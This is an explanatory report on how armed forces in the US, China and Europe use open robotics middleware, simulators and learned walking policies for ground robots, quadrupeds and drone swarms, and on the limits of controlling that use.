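# Military use of open robotics software, robot dogs and humanoid robots, and how far it can be controlled

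## What is a robot's software stack, and why can armies use it?

A robot's software stack is the set of programs between its sensors and its motors, arranged in layers that can each rely on the one beneath. Universities, companies and hobbyists publish much of this software for free. It can run on a warehouse cart, a quadruped (a four-legged robot, often called a robot dog) or a humanoid (a roughly person-shaped robot with two arms and usually two legs). It can also run on an uncrewed ground vehicle (UGV), the wheeled or tracked machine that armies use to carry supplies and deal with explosives.

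Armies wanted such machines before most of the free software existed. The United States had 162 ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan in 2004, mainly for bomb disposal, and more than 7,000 overseas ten years later, according to Army News Service's *Smarter Ground Robots Partnering with Soldiers* (2014). Soldiers drove them mostly by remote control (teleoperation). Small teams can now download far more of the software for a self-driving robot instead of writing it themselves.

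### The layers, from motors to operator

The motors and sensors form the bottom layer of the stack. A typical quadruped has twelve motors, three per leg, each with an encoder that measures the angle of the joint. An inertial measurement unit in the body measures tilt and rotation, and most machines also have cameras or a LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. Each device has its own data format, so the next layer consists of drivers, small programs that each translate between one device and the rest of the software.

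Middleware is the software layer above the drivers. It passes messages between a robot's sensors, planning programs and motors, so that parts written by different people work together. The most widely used open-source robotics middleware is the Robot Operating System (ROS), and ROS 2 is its current generation. Despite its name, ROS runs on top of a conventional operating system, typically Linux.

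Mapping programs use the middleware to collect sensor readings, merge them into a model of the surroundings and estimate the robot's position in it. Planning programs search that model for a route. A legged robot usually also has a policy, a trained program that turns sensor readings into movements. Developers mostly train it in a simulator, a program that models a robot and its surroundings. The policy sits below the planner, which sends it only a speed and a direction, and the policy computes how to move the legs. The operator's interface is at the top, usually a map and a video feed with controls for setting a destination and stopping the robot.

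### ROS and how it passes messages

Willow Garage, a Californian robotics incubator, popularised the first generation of ROS as a research tool in the late 2000s. Companies then built products on it and ran into its limits. ROS 1 lost data over weak wireless links, had no built-in security and relied on one central server to connect its programs (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, *Robot Operating System 2*, 2022). The developers redesigned it from scratch as ROS 2. In 2017 OTTO Motors, a Canadian maker of factory and warehouse robots, became one of the first companies to use ROS 2 on commercial machines.

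In 2014 Brian Gerkey, then chief executive of the foundation behind ROS, told a US defence industry conference that the software had about a million users. By 2019 China had more users than any other country, according to a ROS community report. Open Robotics' *2025 ROS Metrics Report* puts package downloads in 2025 at 984 million, 85% more than the year before, even though most of the data for July are missing. About 1.3 million distinct internet addresses downloaded packages in October 2025, ROS 2 made up 91.2% of downloads, and Open Robotics' list of ROS companies had grown to 1,579. The download figures are only a rough guide to the number of users, and a less reliable one to the number of robots, because one address may belong to a whole laboratory or to a server that fetches the same packages every night. Open Robotics calls its figures ballpark estimates. It also does not track its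 users, so the military share cannot be worked out from these figures.

A running ROS 2 system is a network of nodes, each a program with its own job. The ROS 2 documentation's *Basic Concepts* calls this network the "ROS graph". Nodes exchange most of their data over topics, which are named channels that each carry one type of message. One node publishes on a topic, any number of others subscribe, and the publisher needs no information about the subscribers. The University of Southampton's *ros control* page explains that on a Go2, a small quadruped from the Chinese company Unitree, joint readings arrive on a topic called /joint_states. A developer can add a recorder to that topic, or swap one laser scanner for another, without changing the rest of the system, as long as the message type stays the same.

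When a node needs an answer from another, it can use a service, which returns a single reply to each request. Southampton's Go2 has a service for changing mode, with a "damp" setting that works as an emergency stop. For jobs that take time, such as driving to a destination, ROS 2 has actions, in which a node accepts a goal, reports its progress, and can cancel on request.

The Data Distribution Service (DDS), an open communication standard also used in military, space and financial systems, carries all these messages. Nodes find each other directly, without a central server that could fail. For each connection, the developer chooses between "best effort", which sends each message once, and "reliable", which resends it until the receiver confirms. Best effort suits a camera, because each frame is soon replaced by the next. DDS also offers authentication and encryption, but developers have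 to configure them. The ROS 2 documentation page *Different ROS 2 middleware vendors* lists several interchangeable versions of DDS, free and commercial, along with Zenoh, a lighter protocol suited to difficult networks.

### A quadruped meets a step

Suppose an operator sends a quadruped across a room with a step in the way. Two research systems together cover the whole chain. *Stand, Walk, Navigate* (2025), which used a low-cost quadruped with wheels, supplies the route. *LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026), which used a Go2, controls the legs. The two fit together because the first outputs a velocity command (how fast to move and how fast to turn) and the second takes one as input.

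The operator marks a destination on a map, and the interface sends it as an action to Nav2, an open-source navigation package for ROS 2. In *Stand, Walk, Navigate*, Nav2 used a map that the researchers had made beforehand, converted into a grid in which cells near obstacles have a high penalty. A local planner then simulates many slightly different short paths with a model of the robot's motion, scores each using the grid's penalties, and blends those with low penalties into a single velocity command.

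Meanwhile, the LiDAR publishes its distance measurements on a topic. A mapping node subscribes to them and builds an elevation map, a grid of ground heights. Another node cuts out the patch around the robot, 13 by 11 points spaced 8 centimetres apart, and expresses each height relative to the robot's body. The step appears as a block of larger numbers at the front edge of the patch.

Fifty times a second, the policy node takes in those 143 heights, the velocity command, the angles and speeds of the joints, the rotation and tilt of the body, and its own previous output. It returns twelve target angles, one per joint. On flat ground the robot trots regularly, with diagonal pairs of legs moving together. On uneven ground the paired legs no longer move in sync, and the feet swing higher. When Kordos and colleagues trained the same policy without the height map, the level it reached on the simulator's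 scale of terrain difficulty fell from 3.1 to 1.4.

A faster loop resends the latest targets to the robot 500 times a second, and a controller at each joint converts them into torque, in the standard form

τ = K_p (q* − q) − K_d q̇

where q* is the target angle, q the measured angle and q̇ the speed of the joint. The first term acts as a spring that pulls the leg towards its target, the second as a damper that stops it from overshooting; K_p and K_d set the strength of each. In *Learning Diverse Natural Behaviors for Enhancing the Agility of Quadrupedal Robots* (2025), another Go2 project, the controllers built into the robot did this 1,000 times a second.

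When the front feet land on the step, the encoders measure the new joint angles, the /joint_states topic carries them to every subscriber, and the navigation action sends its progress to the operator's screen. A state machine like the one *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026) describes often supervises the policy. It selects which controller is active and can switch the robot from walking to standing or to a safe state.

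Which of these messages can travel by radio depends largely on timing. Kordos and colleagues added a 20-millisecond delay to two policies in simulation. The speed error rose from 0.19 to 0.26 metres per second with the calmer policy and from 0.17 to 0.47 with the bouncier one. In one run with the bouncier policy, the robot tipped over after about five seconds. The control loop from sensors to legs should therefore run on the robot's own computer, while the radio carries goals to the robot and reports back to the operator. If the link drops, a robot built this way can stay on its feet, but its operator no longer knows where it is or what it is doing.

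### Which layers are open

ROS 2 is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the code without having to give anything back. Most add-on packages have the same licence or a similar one, so an army can use ROS 2 and these packages without asking permission. The mapping and planning layers are mostly open as well, and so are some operator interfaces. For example, Panerati, Sajjadi and colleagues (2026), of the National Research Council Canada, built their free drone software, *aerial-autonomy-stack*, around an existing open-source ground station, and they name defence among the software's applications.

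Makers restrict access to the software layers nearest the motors, some more than others. Unitree publishes development kits, a ROS 2 package, simulator models and training code, and on several of its quadrupeds a programmer can either request a walking speed or command individual joints. Its listed open-source releases do not include the factory walking controller, which turns a requested speed into steps. Unitree also switches off the Go2's internal height map once a user takes control of the joints, so Kordos and colleagues had to add their own LiDAR. Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the Spot quadruped, requires a special-permissions licence for joint control, which it offers through a "controlled-access" product, the *Joint Control API (Beta)*. Kordos and colleagues also trained their policy for Spot in simulation, changing only the motor limits and the weight given to energy use,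 but running it on a physical Spot would require that licence.

A closed walking controller is thus a weak barrier wherever users can control the joints directly, since they can train a replacement. ROS is not indispensable either. In *Stop to Decide* (2026), a Go2 ran entirely on its onboard computer through Unitree's own interface, without ROS 2, a stored map or a learned policy of the researchers' own. But ROS saves labour. Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company whose quadrupeds the US military has used for base security, had 23 employees in August 2021 and about 90% of its software on ROS 2. It brought its Vision 60 robot to customers after roughly 30 engineer-years of work. It finished its autonomy system in a few months and estimated that this would have taken many years without ROS. The headcount is stronger evidence than that estimate, which deserves some discount because it comes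 from the company itself, in an interview with Macenski and colleagues, several of whom worked for the organisation that maintains ROS.

### From the warehouse to the supply route

Navigation software works the same way whatever the robot is carrying. Nav2 takes a grid that scores how strongly the robot should avoid each cell, an estimate of the robot's position and a goal, and it returns a speed and a rate of turn. A cell with a high score may be a shelf or a shell crater. The layer underneath converts the command into wheel speeds or footsteps, so the same planner can serve a cart or a quadruped. The software has also been used extensively in civilian work. By 2022, ROS 2 had coordinated more than two million hours of operation on OTTO's robots, in fleets of over 100 in a single building. ROS 1 had managed 25 on one network.

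Military demand for robots is large. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, including supply runs, evacuations and combat tasks, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The count does not show how many of the vehicles steered themselves or what software they ran, and a remote-controlled vehicle needs very little of the stack described above.

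A supply route near the front also lacks most of the conditions that make a warehouse easy for a robot. The robot in *Stand, Walk, Navigate* moved at up to 0.7 metres per second through structured indoor spaces that the researchers had already mapped. Kordos and colleagues used motion-capture cameras to measure their Go2's position precisely, although their controller can also work from onboard estimates. Heidi Shyu, then the US Army's head of acquisition, said in 2014 that commercial vehicles did well on defined roads with GPS maps, whereas soldiers cross deserts, jungle and rocky hillsides in snow or extreme heat, against an enemy who may jam the robot or capture it. Learned policies have since made rough ground much easier, but withstanding heat, mud and blast still depends on seals, armour and spare parts rather than downloadable software.

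Radio is the other large gap. ROS 2 sends its messages over whatever network is available and does nothing to help that network survive an attack. Macenski and colleagues tested it on an emulated slow wireless link and found that it still delivered data effectively at moderate packet loss, with a marked drop expected at 20%. A nearby jammer can push the loss to 100%. Encryption keeps an enemy from reading or forging commands, but it doesn't prevent jamming. Software can reduce how much data has to cross the link. Panerati and colleagues, for example, keep most of each drone's messages on board and use Zenoh to copy only selected data over unreliable connections. Resisting jamming also requires hardened radios, which change frequency or concentrate their signal, and sensors that can replace satellite positioning when that is jammed too.

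A navigation package also does not aim or fire a weapon. A weapon needs a mount that absorbs recoil, a sight, a firing circuit and rules about who may use it, and a unit needs people trained to drive, repair and recover the machines. The unit also needs replacements for destroyed vehicles, which free software does not provide. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) gives both that figure and the Ukrainian General Staff's tally, which was 3,213 for the whole period since 2022. The two counts conflict, but both put the losses in the thousands.

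### The vocabulary of export control

Governments class some robots, parts and programs as dual-use items, meaning goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular foreign recipient. Under a list-based control, the exporter needs a licence because of what the item is, usually because it exceeds a technical threshold, such as one for a sensor's range or a motor's power. An end-use control depends on who will use the item or for what purpose, whatever its specifications. A warehouse cart below every threshold on the list could still require a licence if the exporter knows that the buyer is an army.

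A licensing officer can apply either test to a robot dog shipped across a border, because the shipment has a seller and a buyer. A ROS package on a public server has no named buyer, and published software raises separate legal questions.

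## How have armed forces used open robotics middleware?

Researchers at military institutions in the United States, China and Germany have built robots on ROS, and nearly all those they have publicly described are prototypes. A US Marine Corps missile launcher is the best candidate for a fielded weapon system with ROS-based code. Its developers took its driving software from an Army library, which the Army has since given up, turning to commercial suppliers instead.

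### Fifty aircraft and one operator

In 2015 the Naval Postgraduate School, a US Navy university in California, flew fifty small aircraft at once, according to Robohub's *Fifty planes in the air running ROS & Gazebo* (2015). Each was a styrofoam wing about 1.4 metres across with two computers on board. One, the autopilot, ran a modified version of ArduPilot, an open-source flight-control program, and kept the aircraft stable. The other ran ROS Indigo, a 2014 release of ROS 1, and sent the autopilot new target positions. The team replaced ROS's own messaging between aircraft with a lighter protocol, which made sense because ROS 1 works poorly over weak wireless links.

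One operator on the ground ordered two groups of 25 aircraft to get into formation. The aircraft in each group compared altitudes, and the highest became the leader. It flew a preset racetrack pattern while the others followed the position it broadcast, each at its own assigned height. One person could command all fifty because the aircraft in each group coordinated automatically. The task was simple, though, and jamming could have broken up the formation because the followers relied on the leader's broadcasts.

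### ROS-Military and the Army's common library

Manufacturers supplied each type of US Army ground robot with its own proprietary control station, which led to duplication. In a briefing for the defence industry, Thomasmeyer, an engineer who also worked on the Army's later software architecture, listed the results: incompatible displays, batteries and radios, a separate controller for each robot, and machines that could not exchange data.

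ROS-Military (ROS-M) is a registry of ROS-compatible packages for military robots, together with the community of government and industry developers who maintain them. In *ROS-Military*, Towler and Bries (2018) conceded that progress towards field-ready autonomous systems had been "disappointingly slow" after decades of investment, and expected shared components to speed it up. According to Robotics and Automation News, the government kept tight control over the code that the community developed, so ROS-M used open-source working methods without making all of the code open. In January 2021, for example, Neya Systems added an off-road route planner that it had refined in an Army programme. The company forecast that the planner would eventually serve every vehicle with the Army's common software (RoboticsTomorrow, *Neya Systems Announces Software Addition to US Army’s RTK*, 2021).

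That common software was the Robotic Technology Kernel (RTK), a government-owned library of ROS modules that developers could combine into a complete driving system. The Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center in Michigan developed it. *Collaborative Migration of an Autonomous Ground Vehicle Software System to ROS 2* (Boulet, DelGizzi and colleagues, 2021) reports that by 2021 RTK had driven vehicles in demonstrations for many programmes over five years.

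The Army also released some of its own robotics software. In October 2020 the center published Data DirectoR, a diagnostic data recorder built on ROS, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The U.S. Army's *GVSC Releases Open Source Robot Data Recording Tool* (2020) describes the tool as a way to make test data comparable between vendors. Every vendor at that autumn's trials at Camp Grayling, Michigan, had to integrate it. Engineers also used it in tests of the Robotic Combat Vehicle, an uncrewed vehicle that the Army wanted as a scout and escort for crewed ones. RTK itself remained government property.

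RTK depended on ROS 1, a public project whose maintainers had scheduled the end of support for May 2025. The Army therefore had to move RTK to ROS 2 or maintain the old middleware alone. Developers from companies, non-profit bodies and federally funded research centres shared the work of moving to ROS 2. In the first stage they changed the structure of the packages as little as possible. Four organisations then took on the larger changes to the architecture. The main lesson Boulet and colleagues drew was that a large, mixed team can manage such a move if it has clear working practices and technical guidance.

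Thomasmeyer, St. John and colleagues (2020), in *An Open, ROS2, AGVRA-Based Autonomy Software Architecture*, had already proposed a target for such changes. Their prototype, codenamed SCION, was a government-owned architecture for ROS 2. It set out how the software divides into modules and how they connect, so that one supplier's planner could replace another's. Under their plan, the Army would require new robots to be compatible with SCION and give manufacturers a baseline version of the software, such as a future RTK. Manufacturers could build on it but would remain responsible for whatever ran on their vehicles. The Army's later decisions superseded this plan.

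### A missile launcher, and the end of RTK

ROGUE-Fires is an uncrewed version of a US light tactical truck that carries a missile launcher. In *Marines adopt Army autonomous software for ROGUE Fires*, Aliotta (2021) reported for the Army that a version of RTK was at its core as of July 2021. The code came from a convoy project in which uncrewed trucks follow a crewed one. The software moved the vehicle, and Aliotta does not say it played any part in choosing targets or firing.

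The Marine Corps fielded six ROGUE-Fires launchers in 2023, according to Janes. In January 2025 it hired Forterra, a Maryland company, to put its own driving software on the vehicle. Defense News' *Marine Corps missile truck first to be produced with off-road autonomy* (2025) calls this the Pentagon's first production contract for off-road self-driving. In a statement carried by MilitaryLeak's *US Marine Corps Expands Autonomous Fires Capability with Oshkosh Defense ROGUE-Fires* (2026), the truck's manufacturer, Oshkosh, describes ROGUE-Fires as the first semi-autonomous ground system that the US military has fielded. The company also says the second production version introduces Forterra's "next-generation" software, with deliveries until 2031.

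The 2023 launchers therefore probably ran code descended from RTK, and so from ROS. This is an inference from a 2021 description of a vehicle still in development. Neither Janes nor Oshkosh identifies the software on the vehicles the Marines received.

By then, industry was complaining that the Army was too attached to RTK, and Army officials conceded that it was not yet good enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). A Senate committee questioned why the Army kept paying for it. In August 2025 Lieutenant General Robert Rasch described a decision to move away from relying only on government software, in Breaking Defense's *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative* (2025). By December RTK was "no more", as the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, confirmed in Breaking Defense's *Possible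 cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025). Miller also said he did not want to create "an RTK for the sky".

The Army awarded Forterra, Overland AI and Scout AI a total of about $15.5 million to adapt their commercial software to an Army vehicle (John, *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*, 2025). A year later, it was still testing but had switched to a different vehicle. Polaris had supplied twelve of its MRZR buggies so that the Army could compare several companies' software on the same type of vehicle (Breaking Defense, *Army subbing Polaris MRZR unmanned trucks for ISVs*, 2026).

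RTK's failure is weak evidence against ROS because the complaints were about the Army's in-house development and the way it buys robots. The commercial alternatives also had problems. After an off-road assessment in June 2024, an Army official said that industry was "nowhere near where people think". Commercial systems can also use ROS, as the example of Ghost Robotics shows, and the coverage of the MRZR trials does not identify the middleware in the competing systems.

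The Army has also kept the idea of common interfaces, but it has dropped the plan to write the driving software itself. Its Mission Autonomy office, activated in February 2026, asks vendors to build to open programming interfaces and avoid proprietary ones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*.

### micROS, a Chinese extension of ROS

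The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In 2016 its researchers published the design of micROS, an open-source project based on ROS and intended to manage groups of robots. They argued that existing robot software mainly served individual machines (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2016, *micROS*). In micROS, a "node" is a whole member of the group, which may be a robot, a computer or a person, rather than a single program as in ROS.

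Each node has the same layers. The upper layer is an interface for programmers and users. The core beneath it has two parts, one managing behaviour and the other managing resources, which include hardware, data, stored knowledge and the relations between members of the group. Another mechanism monitors the robot for failures and changes in its surroundings, and reconfigures the software in response.

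The behaviour layer follows the observe–orient–decide–act loop, a model by the American strategist John Boyd that was first applied to combat. When a group of robots observes, each takes a role that suits its sensors. Yang and colleagues describe what robot i can perceive as

C_i = (α_i1 c_1, α_i2 c_2, …, α_im c_m)

where c_1 to c_m are the kinds of perception available to the group and α_ij is robot i's strength in the j-th kind. A similar list gives the relevance of each kind to the task. The software uses the two to assign roles, then merges the robots' readings.

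In the orient step, the group draws on shared knowledge. Knowledge that no robot uses loses strength over time and moves to slower storage, and the system eventually deletes it. The decision step uses game theory, treating robots and people as players who either form a coalition and share information or compete. For competing teams, micROS looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. It then divides the tasks and plans paths, and a person can intervene. To act together, the robots may follow a leader or use flocking rules, under which each robot avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' velocity and stays close to the group.

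This is a very ambitious design, and the published test covered little of it. Yang and colleagues installed micROS on the university's football robots and measured the timing of one program on the goalkeeper, which processed camera images to find the ball. The images were due at regular intervals, and the largest deviation from the average interval was 38 milliseconds with ordinary ROS and 0.8 with micROS. Yang and colleagues call this an improvement of two orders of magnitude, although the ratio is about 49. Average processing time fell from 40.3 to 36.6 milliseconds per image. At 30 images a second, a new one arrives every 33.3 milliseconds, so on average the program still missed the deadline the researchers had set. The experiment did not measure shared perception, game-theoretic decisions or movement in formation, and the researchers themselves call the work a high-level design.

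The first official release followed in December 2016. According to the project's website (micROS, 2015), which the team kept adding to, it was built on ROS Indigo, the same release that the American aircraft had carried, and on a Chinese version of the Linux system Ubuntu. An extended version, 1.0.1, appeared six years later.

The team also published a separate swarm framework in 2016, a C++ library for programming a group of robots as a unit. ROS Index's *micros_swarm_framework* lists its main building blocks. "Neighbor" represents another robot nearby, and "Swarm" represents a group that the programmer can address together. "Virtual Stigmergy" is a shared table of values that robots keep consistent by passing updates to one another. The framework's permissive licence lets anyone reuse it. According to ROS Index, its demonstrations are simulations of flocking and of one swarm splitting into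 several. The public code dates from September 2018 at the latest, and the index has no version for recent ROS 2 releases such as Humble or Jazzy.

### What the work shows about the PLA

The same university has flown real aircraft with ROS. TWZ's *China Is Hard At Work Developing Swarms Of Small Drones* describes a December 2017 experiment there with about two dozen small drones. *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a flight of 21 fixed-wing aircraft in three groups of seven, each with two leaders and five followers. The planning, vision and guidance modules ran as ROS nodes. A low-rate radio link carried commands, a faster one carried video, and a third let a pilot take over by hand.

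Liu and colleagues point out that the American flight of fifty aircraft did not include coordinated missions. Their own aircraft also recognised and tracked targets. They call the result a prototype.

By the late 2010s, the PLA had engineers who could improve ROS's timing and fly a coordinated swarm with it, and senior researchers who wanted to take the work further. By January 2019, several of the micROS designers were working at the Academy of Military Science, a PLA research body, where Dai, Yi and colleagues extended the design to robots that keep learning (*Parallel Learning Architecture of micROS Powering the Ability of Life-Long Autonomous Learning*, 2019). This suggests institutional support, but it doesn't establish that any PLA unit has received micROS, or that the swarm would work against jamming and air defences. The public evidence is also mostly years old. China discloses much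 less than the United States about what its forces buy, so the lack of a known fielded system is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Europe, Russia and Ukraine

The clearest recent European case is a drone swarm designed to defend against other drones. *A Modular and Scalable System Architecture for Heterogeneous UAV Swarms* (Pommeranz, Heynicke and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which was developed at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, part of the German armed forces. Each drone runs ROS 2 on a small onboard computer, alongside an autopilot that runs the open-source program PX4. One drone or a laptop coordinates the formation, and other drones carry cameras to find intruders. The team tested the system in simulation and in real demonstrations. It is still a research platform that communicates over Wi-Fi, and the team plans a private 5G network for places with heavy interference.

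The European Union is spending more on a related project, iMUGS2, led by the Estonian company Milrem Robotics. It runs from 2025 to 2028 with a budget of €55 million, according to the Belgian Royal Military Academy's *iMUGS2*. Czech Technical University's *Integrated Modular Unmanned Ground System 2 (iMUGS2)* describes the partners' plans to fit new and old military vehicles with autonomous and swarming functions and try them with tactical units. The partners promise an open architecture that would be compatible with ROS 2 but would not require it.

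There is too little evidence to support a conclusion about Russia's or Ukraine's use of middleware. Many Ukrainian drones have open-source autopilots, but these are separate programs that can fly a drone without ROS.

### What armies gain, and what they must add

The most obvious benefit of open middleware is reuse. The Marines' developers built on the Army's convoy software instead of starting from scratch, and Neya could offer one planner for many vehicles. Common interfaces also let a buyer replace one part without replacing the whole robot, and make trials easier to compare.

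Armed forces also gain skilled people, a benefit that is harder to measure but may last longer than any one program. The U.S. Army's *Annually released, government-owned autonomous software plays key role in student competition* reports that student teams used RTK to drive their vehicles at a 2021 competition the Army hosted. Engineers who learn ROS at university can start on a military project with less training. Some civilian contributors object to this overlap between civilian and military work. In a post on the ROS community's forum, *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization*, one complained that the community's work directly supported Army projects such as the Robotic Combat Vehicle and Wingman, an automated gunner platform.

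Armies have mostly added real-time behaviour outside ROS. The American, Chinese and German aircraft all use a separate flight controller for stabilisation and ROS for slower work such as planning and vision, so the aircraft can stay level if a ROS program stalls for a moment. A ground vehicle needs a similar division between route planning and emergency braking.

The security of open robotics middleware needs more work. Dave Lide of the US company Trusted Science and Technology said at the seL4 Summit (2026) that an attacker could use a known flaw in Ubuntu to gain a foothold on a vehicle and crash it. The company's ARSENAL project puts ROS 2 on seL4, a very small operating-system kernel that keeps programs strictly apart. One version retains a reduced Linux, while the other runs ROS 2 directly on seL4, keeping essential functions such as teleoperation but not extras such as visualisation.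 Both were proofs of concept in September 2026.

Lide's company says ROS vehicles "fundamentally lack" security, a judgement that deserves some caution because the company sells the remedy. But ROS 2's own encryption offers little protection once an attacker controls a program that holds the keys, and seL4 addresses that case. Separate work in seL4's *Securing ROS* got basic ROS nodes running on the kernel, but did not yet support cameras or ARM processors, which are common in small robots.

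Safety assurance is the hardest part to transfer from one robot to another. A manufacturer has to show that a particular version of the software fails acceptably on a particular vehicle, and a test on a different chassis provides only part of that evidence. SCION's designers wanted the government to own and share the code, but they left responsibility for safety assurance with the company that built the robot.

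## What do open simulators and robot AI models add?

A small team can use a simulator to train and test a robot it does not yet own, without damaging hardware when the robot falls. A walking policy now takes minutes to train on a single graphics card. Downloadable AI models offer a similar head start for robot arms and hands, but even the best open models fail at more than half of the unfamiliar tasks in a leading test.

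### How a simulated robot learns to walk

Much of the current work builds on a method that Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues described in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained 4,096 simulated copies of ANYmal, a Swiss quadruped, at once on one workstation graphics card. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and under 20 for rough ground, compared with 82 to 120 hours for earlier policies that could also sense the terrain.

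The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts itself to increase that score. The policy starts as an untrained neural network, so at first the copies fall over. The policy's inputs and outputs are much like those of the one that took the Go2 over a step, though it receives 108 ground heights instead of 143. The program adds random variation so that the copies try different movements.

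The reward in this case had nine terms. The two most important were

exp(−|v* − v|² / 0.25) and 0.5 exp(−(ω* − ω)² / 0.25)

where v* is the commanded velocity, v the actual one, and ω* and ω the commanded and actual rates of turn. A robot that matches its commanded velocity exactly earns 1 from the first term, while one that is off by half a metre per second earns 0.37. Most of the other terms are penalties for bouncing, high torque, jerky commands and collisions, and one pays extra for longer steps. No term prescribes a gait, yet the policy always settled on a trot. It often dragged a leg as well, and the researchers had to adjust the weights of the terms before they could use the policy on a real machine.

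After every 24 time steps, about half a second of walking, the algorithm updated the policy. A second network, the critic, estimated how much reward a robot would earn from each situation. The algorithm then raised the probability of movements that earned more than the estimate and lowered the probability of the others. It repeated this cycle 1,500 times, which adds up to about 34 days of walking across all the copies.

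The terrain gets harder as the simulated robots improve. A robot that crosses its square of ground moves to a harder one, and a robot that covers less than half its target distance moves back to an easier one. Steps in the terrain range from 5 centimetres high at the easiest level to 20 at the hardest.

A policy trained in one unchanging simulation would learn to rely on details that don't hold in the real world, so developers vary the simulation at random. Rudin and colleagues varied the friction of the ground, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed each robot every ten seconds. Later projects also vary the robot's weight, its centre of mass, the strength of its joint controllers and the delay before a command takes effect. This gives the policy a better chance of coping with a load on the robot's back or a motor that responds late.

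### From the simulator to the machine

Sim-to-real transfer means running a policy trained in a simulator on a physical robot. The policy no longer changes, but it now receives real sensor readings and sends its targets to real motors. Rudin and colleagues' ANYmal robot walked up and down stairs this way, but the height map it built from its LiDAR was much less accurate than the simulator's. The errors mattered most at high speed, so the researchers limited it to 0.6 metres per second.

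Humanoids are harder to train because they balance on two feet. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking policies for the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1 on one RTX 4090, a graphics card sold to gamers. In the hardest version, the simulated robots were pushed every one to three seconds. The team had less to tune because it used fewer than ten reward terms, when 20 or more had been common. It ran policies on both real robots. With four larger cards, it also trained a G1 to copy human movements, including lifting a box and dancing for more than two minutes. The code is public, but these demonstrations give little idea of how often the robots fail.

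By November 2026, the training time for a G1 had fallen to 46 seconds on four data-centre graphics cards, according to *XMimic and XSoma* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026). Their program also trains a world model, a network that predicts how the robot will move. The policy practises mostly inside this model, which runs about 65 times faster than the simulator. The model also lets the algorithm calculate directly how a change in the policy would affect the reward, instead of inferring this from random trials. On a single card, training took two and a half minutes, compared with nine and a half for Seo and colleagues' method. These times exclude start-up, which adds between 20 seconds and about three minutes. The practice terrain varied by only a few centimetres, and Bohlinger and Peters have not yet tested the policies on a real G1.

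Faster training helps because the first policy seldom works. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers train a policy, watch it go wrong on the robot, correct the simulator and train again. Trials on the robot still take as long as before, but computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 robots in 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, and a 15-minute training run on a gaming card is far below the computing thresholds in laws on AI models.

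Better physics would close only part of the gap between simulation and reality. Panerati and colleagues argue that developers underestimate the losses that occur where separately written programs meet. They therefore build the drone's onboard software from the same files for simulation and for flight. Their simulation includes cameras, onboard computers and the network between drones, and runs more than 20 times faster than real time, so a team could rehearse a day's flying in a little over an hour.

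### Gazebo, MuJoCo and Isaac

Three families of simulators do much of this work, and all are free to download.

| Simulator | Origin | Licence | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazebo | A researchers' side project, later maintained by Willow Garage and then Open Robotics | Apache 2.0 | Testing a complete ROS system with its sensors |
| MuJoCo | Academic researchers, 2012; now Google DeepMind | Apache 2.0 | Modelling joints and contact precisely, for training and checking policies |
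| Isaac Sim and Isaac Lab | NVIDIA, the American chipmaker | Isaac Lab has a permissive BSD licence; parts of Isaac Sim are under NVIDIA's own terms | Training thousands of robots at once and producing realistic camera images |

Developers often combine simulators. *Booster Gym* (2025), a training program for humanoids, used Isaac Gym, an older NVIDIA simulator, because it is fast and widely used, then tested the finished policies in MuJoCo and Webots. A policy that has learned to exploit an error in one simulator's physics will probably fail in another, and it is cheaper to discover this in simulation than on a robot. Isaac requires NVIDIA hardware, whereas Gazebo and MuJoCo also run on ordinary processors.

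DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for much of Gazebo's development, though it did not create the simulator. In 2012 it hired the new Open Source Robotics Foundation, now Open Robotics, to adapt Gazebo for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots. Popular Science's *From DARPA, A Virtual Tool To Revolutionize Robotics* puts the funding at $6 million over three years, enough for ten full-time programmers. IEEE Spectrum's *Open Source Robotics Foundation Officially Announced* describes this as the foundation's first significant money, as far as its reporters knew. Open Robotics describes the challenge as the catalyst for its founding.

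In June 2013, 26 teams entered the virtual round of DARPA's robotics contest. They directed a simulated humanoid through tasks such as driving a utility vehicle and attaching a fire hose, over a communication link that the organisers had deliberately degraded. The teams came from eight countries, including China, according to *Gazebo in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge* (2016). Anyone could download the Gazebo simulator, the robot model and the arena, as DARPA intended. In Robohub's *DARPA’s legacy* (2015), the agency wrote that it wanted to leave behind simulation software as well as better robots, and that it had kept funding Gazebo after the virtual round.

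### XTDrone

Seven years after that contest, a Chinese team published XTDrone, a drone simulator that builds on Gazebo and combines it with ROS and the PX4 autopilot. *XTDrone* (Xiao, Tan and colleagues, 2020) has authors from five institutions. One is the National University of Defense Technology, the PLA university behind micROS. Two belong to China's space industry: the Beijing Institute of Aerospace Systems Engineering and the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which develops the Long March rockets. The others are Beihang and Tongji universities. The XTDrone project page names Xiangke Wang, of the defence university, as the team's adviser. It also lists ground vehicles and boats among the machines the software can simulate.

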